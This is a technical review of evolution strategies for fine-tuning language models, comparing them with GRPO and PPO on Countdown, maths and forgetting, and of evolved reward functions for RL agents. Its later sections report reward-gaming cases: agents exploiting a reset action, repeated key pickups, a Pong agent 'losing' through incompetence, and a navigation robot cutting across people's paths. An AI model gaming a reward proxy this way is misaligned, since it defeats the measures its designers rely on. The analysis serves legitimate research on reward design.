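Subtracting one score in a mirrored pair from the other cancels whatever they have in common, so the benefit depends on how strongly the two scores are correlated. Ba and colleagues measured this correlation on a language model with 1.5 billion weights. When the score was the model's loss in classifying a fixed batch of sentences, the correlation was 0.92, and the variance of the difference was 16% of the variance of a single score. When the model had to write out solutions to mathematics problems, the correlation was 0.13, and the variance of the difference was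 almost twice that of a single score. A perturbation can change an early word in a solution, which may change everything after it. In a matched training run on the mathematics problems, they found no advantage in mirrored pairs.

Programs also rescale the scores before using them. Suppose four copies score 2, 3, 4 and 91. Their *z-scores*, the distances from the mean in standard deviations, are −0.60, −0.58, −0.55 and 1.73, so the last copy largely determines the direction of the step. Replacing scores with ranks gives evenly spaced values such as −0.5, −0.17, 0.17 and 0.5, so one lucky result can no longer dominate. Both methods make the step independent of the units of the score, but they also give the scores the same spread in every generation. Even if the scores differed only by luck, the z-scores would have a standard deviation of one, and the update would move θ a full-sized step in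 a random direction.

With *shared random seeds*, each machine can regenerate any other machine's noise, so the machines exchange only scores and seeds. For a model with seven billion weights at two bytes each, thirty perturbed copies would take up 420 gigabytes, while thirty seeds and thirty scores at four bytes each take up 240 bytes.

In 2017, Salimans and colleagues combined mirrored sampling, ranks and shared seeds in a system for robots and Atari games, with noise of one fixed width for all weights. They also normalised the signals inside the Atari networks, because otherwise some perturbed networks chose the same action whatever was on the screen, which left the scores uninformative. Qiu and colleagues say the system needed a population of 10,000 or more, while Sarkar and colleagues give a maximum of 1,440. In either case, needing thousands of evaluations for networks of a few million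 weights suggested that the method would be impractical for billions. Among the later examples that Qiu and colleagues list, the largest network trained with an evolution strategy had about three million weights.

### What CMA-ES adds

The noise in Salimans and colleagues' method is equally wide in every direction, which is inefficient if the score is much more sensitive to some directions than to others. For example, if high scores lie along a long, narrow ridge running diagonally across two weights, noise wide enough to make progress along the ridge puts most copies over the side, while noise narrow enough to keep them on it makes progress slow.

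Covariance matrix adaptation (CMA-ES), which Hansen and Ostermeier developed around 2001, learns the shape of the noise during the search. It draws copies from a normal distribution with mean θ and covariance s²C, where s is the overall step size and C is a matrix that describes the shape. In each generation the program does the following:

1. It ranks the copies and moves θ to a weighted average of the better ones.
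2. It changes C so that the steps which led to good copies become more likely.
3. It compares the path of θ over recent generations with a random path. If successive moves keep pointing the same way, it increases s, and if they cancel out, it reduces s.

A simplified version of the second step shows how the shape changes. If C starts as the identity matrix, the two weights vary independently with variance 1. The two best copies took the steps (2, 2) and (1, 1). Taking the outer product of each step with itself and averaging the results gives a matrix in which every entry is 2.5. If the program mixes 20% of this matrix with 80% of the old C, both variances become 1.3 and the covariance becomes 0.5. In the next generation, the two weights tend to rise and fall together, and more copies land on the ridge.

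For d weights, C has d(d + 1)/2 distinct entries. Akiba and colleagues' search over six merging numbers needed 21. The walking robot's 140 weights would need 9,870, which is still manageable, but seven billion weights would need more than 10¹⁹. Researchers who used CMA-ES on language models therefore restricted it to a small part of the model. Qiu and colleagues cite studies that tuned the 325 weights of a final layer and up to 1,600 numbers in small added matrices, and ESSA (2025) applies CMA-ES to another reduced set of weights. Researchers returned to round noise to change all the weights at once.

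### Thirty copies of a language model

Qiu and colleagues' method is plainer than the 2017 system. Each generation adds noise of scale σ = 0.001 to every weight of the model, for N = 30 copies. Each copy answers the training prompts by always choosing its most probable next word (*greedy decoding*), a rule scores the answers, and the program converts the 30 average scores to z-scores Zᵢ. The update is

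θ ← θ + α · (1/N) · Σ Zᵢεᵢ,

with α = 0.0005, which already includes the factor 1/σ. The team left out mirrored sampling, ranks and the usual gradient optimisers on purpose, to test the basic algorithm. To save memory, the program adds the noise one layer at a time to a single copy of the model, scores it, and then regenerates the same noise from its seed and subtracts it.

They compared this with two RL methods. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) limits how far each update can change the model's behaviour and usually trains a second network to predict rewards. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) replaces the second network's predictions with a comparison between several answers to the same prompt, z-scoring their rewards within the group. If two of eight answers are correct, the correct ones get +1.73 and the others −0.58. Backpropagation then raises the probability of every word in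 the above-average answers and lowers it for every word in the below-average ones. This evolution strategy normalises scores in the same way as GRPO, but across whole models instead of answers from a single model.

The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, it can use 2, 5 and 8 to make 42 with 8 × 5 + 2. The team trained on 200 puzzles and tested on 2,000 others. Qwen models come from Alibaba and Llama models from Meta, and the number in each name is the model's size in billions of weights.

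| Model | Before training (%) | PPO (%) | Best version of GRPO (%) | Evolution strategy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.7 | 14.2 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 10.0 | 20.1 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4 | 11.2 | 14.9 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 | 35.3 | 47.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

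The evolution strategy came first on all seven models with one set of hyperparameters, and all methods had the same number of scored answers. Its lead over the best RL result ranged from 0.9 to 16.7 points. On some models, though, the difference between two GRPO implementations was at least as large as that lead. On Qwen-2.5-1.5B, one reached 13.9% and the other 27.8% with the same group size. Qiu and colleagues say they tuned every RL baseline by grid search, but their appendix lists a search only for PPO and the first GRPO implementation, over four combinations of settings. The second implementation, usually the stronger one, used its library's standard configuration for mathematics. Better tuning of the baselines might have narrowed the evolution strategy's lead.

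In mathematics, they compared their model with three that other teams had trained by RL, and the methods performed about equally well. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, the evolution strategy raised a seven-billion-weight model from 53.0% to between 76.6% and 80.6%, depending on the checkpoint, while the RL models scored between 78.0% and 80.6%. On the 30 problems of a 2024 competition for American school students, its three checkpoints solved six, ten and six, differences too small to mean much. One of the RL models had also learned from different training data, so the comparison tests whether the evolution strategy can reach the usual range more than it tests which algorithm is better.

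The February 2026 revision added two kinds of puzzle. Training raised a 3-billion-parameter model's score on Sudoku from 2.5% to 69.5%, and a 14-billion-parameter model's score on ARC-AGI, which requires working out a rule from a few coloured grids, from 0.2% to 29.5%. Neither test included an RL baseline.

### A stronger opponent

The first independent comparison did not reproduce the lead over RL. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used Qiu and colleagues' own code to compare the evolution strategy with GRPO on four tasks and two small models, again with 200 training examples per task. GRPO was ahead in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was Llama-3.2-1B on GSM8K, a collection of primary-school word problems, where the evolution strategy scored 55.2% and GRPO 53.8%. Most of the gaps were three or four points,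 but on Countdown with the same Llama model, GRPO reached 37.6% and the evolution strategy only 15.2%.

Both teams tested the same two models on Countdown, so their figures can be put side by side.

| Model | ES, Qiu and colleagues (%) | Best RL, Qiu and colleagues (%) | ES, Abdi and colleagues (%) | GRPO, Abdi and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 37.3 | 31.0 | 53.0 | 56.4 |
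| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.8 | 14.9 | 15.2 | 37.6 |

Part of the difference comes from how the two studies measured accuracy. Qiu and colleagues report test accuracy after a fixed 500 updates. Abdi and colleagues report the highest validation accuracy at any point in training, which raises every method's score because the best of many checkpoints is partly lucky. That could explain why both methods scored higher with Qwen in the study by Abdi and colleagues, but it can't explain the Llama results, where the evolution strategy scored about the same in both studies while GRPO's score more than doubled. The most likely cause is how each team configured GRPO. Both used the same RL library for at least some runs, so the settings probably mattered more than the code.

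Qiu and colleagues gave reinforcement learning and the evolution strategy the same number of answers, so their RL runs used more computation, yet they performed worse. Running a model forward takes about two arithmetic operations per weight for each word-piece, and backpropagation takes about four more. GRPO often also runs a frozen copy of the original model for reference, which adds another two. With that copy included, one GRPO training answer takes about as much computation as four answers under an evolution strategy.

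Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, found an advantage for the other method. They trained a four-billion-weight Qwen model separately on four tasks: Countdown, mathematics, chemistry questions and BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage.

| Task | Before training (%) | GRPO (%) | ES, 100 updates (%) | ES, 300 updates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5 | 74.5 | 75.1 | 78.6 |
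| Mathematics | 61.8 | 68.8 | 72.4 | 74.0 |
| Chemistry | 63.4 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 76.5 |
| BoolQ | 83.7 | 86.6 | 87.2 | 88.1 |

The longer run beat GRPO on every task, but it used about 11 times as much computation as GRPO, and the shorter run used 3.7 times as much. Hoy and colleagues did tune the GRPO baseline, choosing the best of four learning rates. The results show that the evolution strategy can reach GRPO's accuracy on these tasks, but not that it can do so with as little computation.

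### One answer or thirty-two

Ba and colleagues gave the two methods equal computation. Besides *Pass@1*, the chance that a single answer is correct, they measured *Pass@K*, the chance that at least one of K answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its Pass@K on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^K. The two measures can rank models differently. Suppose a test has two problems. A model that always solves one and never solves the other scores 50% on both Pass@1 and Pass@32. A model that solves each with probability 0.3 scores 30% on Pass@1 but almost 100% on Pass@32.

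They trained three models on GSM8K and tested each on six benchmarks. They trained a fourth model on harder mathematics and tested it on four mathematics benchmarks. The table gives the averages.

| Model | Measure | Before training (%) | GRPO (%) | Evolution strategy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Pass@1 | 41.0 | 42.9 | 41.5 |
| | Pass@32 | 80.2 | 79.9 | 80.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Pass@1 | 44.1 | 47.1 | 45.9 |
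| | Pass@32 | 78.6 | 77.0 | 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Pass@1 | 60.1 | 61.0 | 59.6 |
| | Pass@32 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Pass@1 | 47.7 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| | Pass@32 | 77.4 | 78.0 | 78.9 |

On every model, GRPO had the better Pass@1 and the evolution strategy had the better Pass@32, although most of the differences were small. On Qwen2.5-7B, the evolution strategy lowered Pass@1.

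Ba and colleagues link the result to the variety of a model's answers. GRPO makes already successful answers more probable. In their GSM8K run with the 1.5-billion-weight model, the next-word probabilities became much more concentrated under GRPO but changed little under the evolution strategy. If a model trained with GRPO stops producing a rare route to a correct answer, drawing more answers no longer helps.

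Their theoretical argument begins with the advantage of sampling answers from different models. If two perturbed models solve a problem with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, taking one answer from each gives at least one correct answer with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.84, compared with 0.75 for two answers from a single model with the average success probability of 0.5. But users receive only one model after training, not the population of thirty-two. Ba and colleagues prove that an update can transfer the advantage to the central model if its success rates stay close enough to those of the reward-weighted population. They do not prove that training meets this condition, so their case depends mainly on the benchmark scores.

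They also tried the two methods in sequence, with the same total number of updates. On the harder mathematics, ES followed by GRPO reached 52.3% on Pass@1 and 79.2% on Pass@32, nearly matching GRPO alone on Pass@1 and slightly beating ES alone on Pass@32. Which method is preferable depends on the use. Pass@32 is more relevant when someone can sample 32 answers and check automatically for a correct one, and Pass@1 when the user gets only one answer.

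### Weights that wander

In all these experiments, the score measured only the task being trained, so models were not rewarded for keeping their other abilities. Abdi and colleagues tested whether those abilities declined, a loss known as *catastrophic forgetting*. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown and repeatedly measured it on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday description. The evolution strategy had nearly reached its best Countdown score after about 200 updates, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling after that, to about 10% below its best value. Under GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed steady.

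After 500 updates, the evolution strategy had moved the weights about 1,000 times as far from the original model as GRPO had. It had also changed nearly all of them, whereas GRPO had changed about 95% of the weights by less than a millionth. Abdi and colleagues concluded that these large, widespread changes cause the forgetting. Their evidence for the forgetting itself came from one model, one training task and one test of earlier abilities.

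Hoy and colleagues worked out why the weights move so far. If the score did not depend on the weights at all, the z-scores would be pure luck but would still have a standard deviation of one. Each update would then add random noise of variance α²/N to every weight, and after T updates the expected squared distance from the start would be

α²Td/N.

This is a random walk, and the formula for its distance has no adjustable constants. For the four-billion-weight model, with α = 0.00075, N = 30 and T = 100, the formula gives a distance of 86.8. The measured distance was 87.3, compared with 1.00 for GRPO. After 400 updates on four tasks, the formula gives 173.7, and the measured distance was 173.0. Almost all of the movement is therefore what an uninformative score would have produced.

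On a straight slope, the useful uphill part of each step averages at most α, or 0.00075, while the random part has a length of about 8.7. The model can still learn because most of the random directions hardly affect its output on the task. Hoy and colleagues tested this by mixing the weights of the ES and GRPO solutions in different proportions. Accuracy did not collapse anywhere between the two, even though the methods had moved the weights in almost perpendicular directions. Uriot and Izzo's plain averages failed because their parent networks had trained from different random weights, whereas these two solutions started from the same model.

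Directions that don't affect the training task may still affect other abilities. Hoy and colleagues trained the model on all four tasks in turn, with 100 updates each. With the evolution strategy, its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8%, while with GRPO it rose to 78.3%. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about format and length, the score rose 2.2 points with the evolution strategy and fell 1.3 with GRPO. A Llama model with three billion weights, tested with a single random seed, showed a clearer loss. With the evolution strategy, its Countdown score fell from 37.4% just after training on that task to 20.3% after the three later tasks. With GRPO, it rose from 37.8% to 40.3%.

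Ba and colleagues disagree that large weight changes necessarily cause forgetting. Their evolution strategy moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO did. Yet for the three models trained on GSM8K, average Pass@32 on five benchmarks outside the training task rose by 0.2 to 2.2 points under the evolution strategy and fell by 0.1 to 1.6 points under GRPO. Pass@1, which is closer to what Abdi and colleagues measured, favours GRPO, which gained 0.7 to 2.3 points. The evolution strategy's changes in Pass@1 ranged from a loss of 0.5 points to a gain of 1.4, and no drop on either measure was large enough to count as catastrophic forgetting.

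They also reset the smallest changes to zero, which returned about 78% of the changed weights to their original values. Accuracy on the training task changed by less than half a point. They infer that a small set of larger changes produces most of the improvement. A random walk also makes most changes small and a few large, so the uneven sizes alone are weak evidence of which weights matter. The retained accuracy is better evidence, except for Qwen2.5-7B, which training had not improved on the task.

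Ba and colleagues attribute the earlier forgetting to overfitting, since Abdi and colleagues trained on only 200 examples. But the experiments also differed in other ways. By the random-walk formula, the typical change to one weight is α√(T/N), which depends on the step size α and the number of updates T. GSM8K has 7,473 training problems, so two passes in batches of 64 take about 234 updates.

| Experiment | Training problems | Updates | α | Typical random change per weight | Earlier abilities under ES |
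|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ba and colleagues, GSM8K | 7,473 | 234 | 0.00025 | 0.0007 | average Pass@1 from −0.5 to +1.4 points |
| Hoy and colleagues, one task | 200 | 100 | 0.00075 | 0.0014 | MMLU −0.5 points |
| Abdi and colleagues, Countdown | 200 | 500 | 0.0005 | 0.0020 | HellaSwag about 10% below its best |
| Hoy and colleagues, four tasks | 4 × 200 | 400 | 0.00075 | 0.0027 | MMLU −3.7 points |

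The row for Abdi and colleagues assumes that they kept Qiu and colleagues' step size along with their code. On that assumption, the weights in Ba and colleagues' GSM8K runs drifted only about a third as far as those in Abdi and colleagues' runs. Losses are larger in the experiments with more drift, though the tests differ too much for an exact comparison. The experiment with the least drift also had by far the most training data, so either drift or the amount of data could explain the pattern in the table.

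Two of Hoy and colleagues' findings favour drift over overfitting. They saw no overfitting in their single-task training curves, despite using only 200 problems per task. When they pushed a trained model further along the ES direction, it lost general ability at about the same rate as when they pushed it in a random direction. Overfitting to particular puzzles would not explain why random directions do similar damage. Separating the two causes would require repeating the Countdown run with thousands of puzzles and the same step size and number of updates.

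Stopping training early would help under either explanation. Abdi and colleagues' model lost ability long after its Countdown score had levelled off. In Hoy and colleagues' sequence of tasks, 300 updates per task damaged earlier skills much more than 100 did. The training score does not measure this loss, so designers need a separate test of the abilities they want to keep.

### Larger populations through low-rank noise

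The random-walk formula suggests another remedy, because the squared drift shrinks in proportion to N. Large populations are hard to run on a language model, since each copy has its own version of every weight matrix. Sarkar and colleagues' method, EGGROLL, reduces that cost by giving the noise a simpler structure. For a matrix with m rows and n columns, it draws two thin random matrices, A with m rows and B with n rows, each with r columns, and uses

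E = ABᵀ/√r

as the noise. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, ordinary noise has 16.8 million entries. With r = 1, A and B together have 8,192.

The method saves time because every perturbed matrix is the shared matrix plus a small correction. The graphics processor can pass the inputs of all copies through the shared matrix in one large operation, then add each copy's correction from its own A and B. Sarkar and colleagues report a speed of up to 91% of what the same hardware achieves when it only runs the unperturbed model, and about a hundred times that of ordinary evolution strategies at large population sizes. Each copy's noise has only rank r, but the update sums the noise of all N copies and can reach rank Nr.

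Sarkar and colleagues needed this speed to train an integer-only language model from scratch, because each update used up to 1,048,576 perturbations. The model's error on new text was 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a model trained by backpropagation. But the backpropagation model had a different architecture and used plain gradient descent, which engineers don't normally use for such models, and both errors are high by modern standards. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the method works at this scale than that it beats backpropagation. Sarkar and colleagues also fine-tuned RWKV-7 models, whose fixed-size memory allows very large batches, on reasoning tasks and report results competitive with GRPO.

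In Qiu and colleagues' method, each of 30 perturbed copies of the model answers many prompts, while EGGROLL can use a different perturbation for every answer. At the same step size, going from 30 copies to 3,000 would cut the random drift to a tenth if each copy still answered as many prompts, but that would take 100 times as many answers. Spreading the same number of answers over more copies helps less, because each copy's score is then based on fewer answers and is noisier. After z-scoring, noisier scores shorten the useful part of the step.

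## Evolving reward functions and optimising against reward models

Researchers can evolve a reward function as well as a network. An outer search proposes reward functions, and an agent learns from each one by reinforcement learning. Evolution can also train a policy against a fixed reward model, whose predicted ratings are the fitness score. Evolving reward functions requires a separate score to select among them, but training against a fixed reward model uses no score beyond the model's own ratings.

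### Two loops

The *two-level loop* separates the reward that an agent learns from and the measure by which its designers judge the result. One round has four steps:

1. The outer search proposes a reward function r.
2. An agent trains on r from scratch, which produces a policy π_r.
3. The program runs π_r on the task and scores it with the *outer fitness* F.
4. The outer search uses F(π_r) to propose new rewards.

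The search looks for the r that maximises F(π_r). F can measure success well and still be a poor reward to train on, because an untrained agent may succeed too rarely to learn from it. Suppose an agent must pick up a key and open a door, and F counts opened doors. An untrained agent picks up the key in one episode in 50, and opens the door in one in 50 of those. It therefore succeeds once in 2,500 episodes, so a training run of 1,000 episodes will probably contain no successes. If r also rewards picking up the key, the agent gets about 20 rewards in that run even before it improves. Once it picks up the key every time, it opens the door by chance in one episode in 50 and can learn that step too.

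The extra reward can also teach the wrong behaviour. If r rewards every pickup, the agent may learn to drop the key and pick it up again until the episode ends. The outer search will discard such a reward, because an agent trained on it opens no doors. This correction takes a lot of computation, since every evaluation in the outer search is a complete training run.

### From inherited evaluations to optimal rewards

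*Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020) describes an early version that Ackley and Littman built in 1991. Each simulated agent inherited an action network, which chose its behaviour, and an evaluation network, which produced its reward. Learning adjusted the action network during the agent's life, while the evaluation network changed only through evolution between generations.

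Singh, Lewis and Barto gave the idea a formal definition in 2009. An *optimal reward* is one whose trained agents achieve the highest expected fitness over a given distribution of environments. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, write the quantity to maximise as

J(η) = E[G],

where η stands for the parameters of the reward function and G is the total task reward an agent collects over its whole life, which may contain many episodes. The average covers random starting policies and random tasks. "Optimal" is therefore relative to a fitness function, a set of environments and a learning algorithm. Changing any of them may change which reward is best.

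Singh, Lewis and Barto searched exhaustively through simple rewards and found that the best one could differ from the fitness function itself. Zheng and colleagues used gradients to learn more complex rewards. Each policy update depends smoothly on the reward's parameters, η, so backpropagation can calculate how changing the reward would affect the agent's later success. Because an agent's lifetime may contain thousands of updates, they stopped the calculation after a fixed number and trained a second network to estimate the remaining return. Evolutionary search avoids this approximation because it uses only the final score. The rewards that Zheng and colleagues learned also worked for other kinds of agents and in environments with changed dynamics, where transferred policies did not generalise well, because a reward specifies what to achieve and lets a new agent work out how.

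A small experiment with the game Pong shows that an evolved reward can satisfy an outer fitness literally, without the agent learning anything. *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang, 2021) searched over eight reward functions. Each assigned 0 or 1 to three ball positions: behind the left paddle, between the paddles, and behind the right paddle, which the agent controlled. When the goal was to win, the surviving function gave a reward when the ball was behind the opponent's paddle. When the goal was to lose, the surviving function never gave a reward, so the agent learned nothing and lost as an untrained player does. The outer fitness counted lost points, so an agent could score well through incompetence as well as through skill at losing.

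Jaderberg and colleagues used the two-level loop in 2019 for agents that played capture the flag in teams. Each agent learned from its own weighting of events in the game, and population-based training adjusted those weights according to which agents won matches. The best weighting can change during such a run. Abrantes and colleagues point out in their 2020 paper that each agent's behaviour is part of the others' environment, so a fixed reward may not stay optimal while they are all learning.

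### Evolving a whole loss function

*Evolved Policy Gradients* (2018) evolves the entire loss that an agent minimises. The loss is a small network that maps the agent's recent observations and actions to a number, and the agent trains its policy by gradient descent on that number. An evolution strategy adjusts the loss network's weights, using 64 perturbed copies at each outer step. Each copy's score is the average final return of four simulated robots trained on it. The 5,000 outer steps take 1.28 million training runs in total.

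A loss with random weights is useless, so the search begins with a standard policy-gradient loss and phases it out over the first 500 steps. In most of the experiments, the finished loss receives no reward signal. It can still train the robot because the outer search used the reward to shape the loss, and the robot can identify its task from what it observes. The evolved loss trained robots faster than PPO on the kinds of task used in the search. The comparison somewhat favours the evolved loss, because PPO does poorly with the small batches used in the experiments and had no earlier experience of the tasks.

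Tests outside the search conditions gave mixed results. In one, the outer search used only four-legged robots whose targets lay to the right. New robots trained with the evolved loss learned to reach targets on the left, while robots using a competing method, which carried over a learned policy instead of evolving a loss, kept walking right. In another, the search used training runs of 128 policy updates, but the test runs continued for 1,536. Performance declined after 128 updates and eventually collapsed. The outer fitness had measured only the policy at the end of 128 updates, so selection had never penalised losses that led to poor performance later. Starting some of the search's training runs from already trained policies fixed the problem.

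### Reward code written by language models

A language model can propose rewards as readable program code. In Eureka, which Ma, Liang and colleagues presented in 2024, the model receives a description of the task and the environment's source code, then writes a batch of reward functions. Eureka trains an agent on each one and adds the best reward function and its results to the prompt for the next batch. The language model replaces random mutation, and its changes can draw on general knowledge of what makes robots fall over.

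*R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies a weakness in Eureka, which builds each batch on the best reward from the previous batch alone, so one poor batch can lose earlier progress. R2E keeps the five best rewards found so far. It also uses three prompts for the language model, one for trying something new, one for cautiously refining the best reward, and one for combining two good rewards. The search produces 16 rewards in each of five rounds and moves gradually from novelty to refinement.

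Chang and colleagues compared the methods on six simulated robot tasks. On their scale, agents trained with only a success signal score 0 and agents trained with an expert's hand-written reward score 1. Eureka averaged 1.46 and R2E 2.49. Most of that difference comes from one task, in which a robot arm opens a cabinet. R2E scored 8.13 on that task because the expert's reward did badly. Over the other five tasks, Eureka averaged 1.13 and R2E 1.36.

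The agents in these experiments never trained directly on the outer fitness, but the outer fitness was still a proxy. For a four-legged robot, it was forward speed, which leaves out as much as distance did for the walking robot.

Zhao, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *EvoNav*, applied the approach to a robot that must cross a crowd, and reduced the amount of training needed. Their search has three stages:

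- **Recorded journeys.** The program ranks existing trajectories by simple rules, putting success first, then progress, then avoidance of collisions. A candidate reward scores well if it ranks the same trajectories in a similar order. No agent trains at this stage.
- **Short training runs.** Each of eight surviving rewards trains a small policy for 8,000 steps. The language model reads the results and edits the reward, and this repeats 16 times.
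- **Full training runs.** Each reward trains a full policy for ten million steps, with three rounds of edits.

Zhao and colleagues show that the scores have similar distributions at all three stages, as evidence that the stages that use less compute predict the results of full training. Similar distributions alone do not show that the same rewards do well at each stage. The final result is better evidence. The table compares policies that share an architecture and training procedure but were trained on three different rewards, in crowds where people may change direction.

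| Measure | Hand-written reward | Eureka | EvoNav |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal (%) | 89.35 | 86.71 | 93.22 |
| Collided with a person (%) | 7.88 | 10.03 | 4.47 |
| Ran out of time (%) | 2.77 | 3.26 | 2.31 |
| Time spent in people's predicted paths (%) | 4.18 | 7.26 | 7.71 |
| Average closest distance to a person (m) | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.42 |

EvoNav's robot reached its goal more often and hit fewer people, but it spent nearly twice as much of its time in people's way. In crowds where people kept to their course, the intrusion rate rose from 3.06% to 8.89%. Zhao and colleagues illustrate their method with an episode in which the evolved reward produces wide, considerate detours, but the averages suggest that this episode is unrepresentative. They treat intrusion as a secondary measure and leave it out of the first-stage rules. The simulated people avoid one another but do not react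 to the robot, so cutting across somebody's path affects the success rate only if it ends in a collision, whereas a real pedestrian would have to stop or swerve.

### A pre-registered test

An evolved reward that does well in the search that produced it may still fail elsewhere. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) tested this on a task and an exploit that the search had not included. The agents were trained with PPO in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with keys, doors and boxes. Their reward was the task's own reward plus an evolved one.

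The evolved reward works like a set of appetites. The agent has four needs, each a number h between 0 and 1 that starts every episode at 0.5. Seeing a new view, picking up an object, dropping one, and changing the state of a door or opening a box each relieve one need. At every step the reward is the fall in

V(h) = Σ wₖhₖ²,

where wₖ is the weight of need k. Each need also has a relief, the amount by which one event reduces it, and a refill rate. Four needs with three settings each give twelve numbers to search.

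CMA-ES eventually produced a reward in which the pickup need had a weight of 0.632, a relief of 0.633 and no refill. The first pickup in an episode takes the need from 0.5 to 0 and gives a reward of 0.632 × 0.5² = 0.158. Further pickups give no reward, so the agent can't gain by picking up the same key repeatedly.

CMA-ES tried 120 settings, in 12 generations of 10, and a random search tried 120 more from the same ranges. Each setting was used to train six agents, three on each of two tasks that involve fetching a key and opening a door. Fitness was the average success rate over the whole of training, which favours rewards that help agents learn quickly. The three best settings from each method were then each used to train 20 more agents with new random seeds, bringing the total to 1,560 training runs and about 3.1 billion steps of experience. Metoyer had published the random-search settings,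 the selection rule and every planned statistical test in a public repository before the first search run, so readers can check that the main tests were not chosen to suit the results.

| Method | Score in the search | Score with new seeds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 0.707 | 0.587 | −0.120 |
| CMA-ES (selected) | 0.692 | 0.596 | −0.096 |
| CMA-ES | 0.676 | 0.497 | −0.179 |
| Random search (selected) | 0.610 | 0.632 | +0.022 |
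| Random search | 0.584 | 0.626 | +0.042 |
| Random search | 0.510 | 0.619 | +0.108 |

All three CMA-ES finalists fell and all three random-search finalists rose, so every random-search finalist ended up ahead of every CMA-ES finalist. The falls look like the winner's curse, since each search score used only three runs per task. But the random-search finalists were also chosen as the best of 120 noisy scores, and the winner's curse does not explain why they rose. Metoyer suggests that differences between the sets of seeds may have contributed, but tested neither explanation.

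The best finalist from each method went to a final evaluation with 20 new agents per task. This evaluation added a third task, a corridor with several doors, which neither search had used. The scores are again average success rates over training.

| Reward added to the task's own | Key and door (searched) | Unlock and pick up (searched) | Corridor (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.286 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
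| Bonus for novelty | 0.603 | 0.006 | 0.064 |
| Random search | 0.867 | 0.294 | 0.298 |
| CMA-ES | 0.837 | 0.349 | 0.457 |
| Hand-designed needs | 0.903 | 0.073 | 0.768 |

On the held-out task, the CMA-ES reward significantly outperformed the random-search reward, the novelty bonus and the task reward alone, as Metoyer had predicted. On the two tasks used in the search, the planned tests did not show that it was better than the random-search reward. In the corridor, only four of the 20 agents trained with the CMA-ES reward learned to solve the task reliably.

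All 20 agents succeeded in the corridor with a hand-designed reward from Metoyer's earlier work. Agents there received the reward only for picking up keys and opening the one locked door, so its designer had built in knowledge of the task. On the unlock-and-pick-up task, where agents received it for any pickup or for opening any door, it did much worse than the evolved reward. Metoyer suggests that the evolved reward may fall short in the corridor because agents receive it for opening only one door, and they may have to open another before they reach the locked one. The experiment did not record door openings, so this remains a guess.

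Random search probably kept pace because the problem was easy. Metoyer's later analysis suggests that four yes-or-no choices mattered most, namely whether pickups and doors each had a positive weight and whether the need tied to each stayed empty once relieved. A random setting gets all four right one time in 16, so 120 draws should include seven or eight such settings.

### The reset action

Metoyer then retrained the CMA-ES reward on the key-and-door task with one change. An action that had previously done nothing now set all four needs to zero and rewarded the agent for the reduction. The average success rate fell from 0.829 to 0.136, and the number of agents that solved the task fell from all 20 to four. Agents with no added reward had scored 0.286, though with different seeds, so the evolved reward was probably now worse than no added reward.

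The extra reward from the exploit was small. All four weights are positive, so the total reward in an episode cannot exceed the value of the needs at the start, 0.64, however often the agent resets them. Agents with the reset action collected a reward of 0.637 per episode, compared with 0.592 for those without it. The reset may have been harmful mainly because it removed guidance. One early press gives almost all the reward at once, after which picking up the key and opening the door add none.

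The agents' later behaviour fits this explanation better than a compulsion to press the button. Near the end of training they pressed it on 7.9% of steps, less often than an agent choosing at random among the seven actions would, and their choices were still close to random. But the explanation is an inference from the formula, and it doesn't account for results below those of agents with no added reward.

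The experiment used small grid worlds, one learning algorithm in one configuration, and one held-out task. It compared only one selected reward from each method, so it doesn't show whether CMA-ES or random search is better in general. The reset test covered one reward on one task, where each press took only a single step. Within those limits, the fall was large, and Metoyer had fixed the prediction in advance.

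### What the outer fitness leaves undecided

Further searching in the same worlds would not have protected the agents from the reset. No agent could reset its needs during the search, so a second reward function identical to the evolved one, except that it gave nothing for a reset, would have trained identical agents and received identical scores. Selection can favour one reward function over another only if they lead to different scores under the outer fitness and in the environments used. Metoyer recommends adding foreseeable exploits to the selection environments, which would let selection distinguish between such reward functions, but only for exploits that somebody has foreseen.

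The choice of outer fitness has the same limitation. Designers can justify training an agent on reward r by showing that agents trained on r score highly on F, but the search cannot show that F is the right measure, because F is an input to the search. They could evolve F too, but they would then need another fitness function to choose between versions of F, and that function would also need justifying. An evolved reward can therefore be no better justified than the fitness function and environments used to select it.

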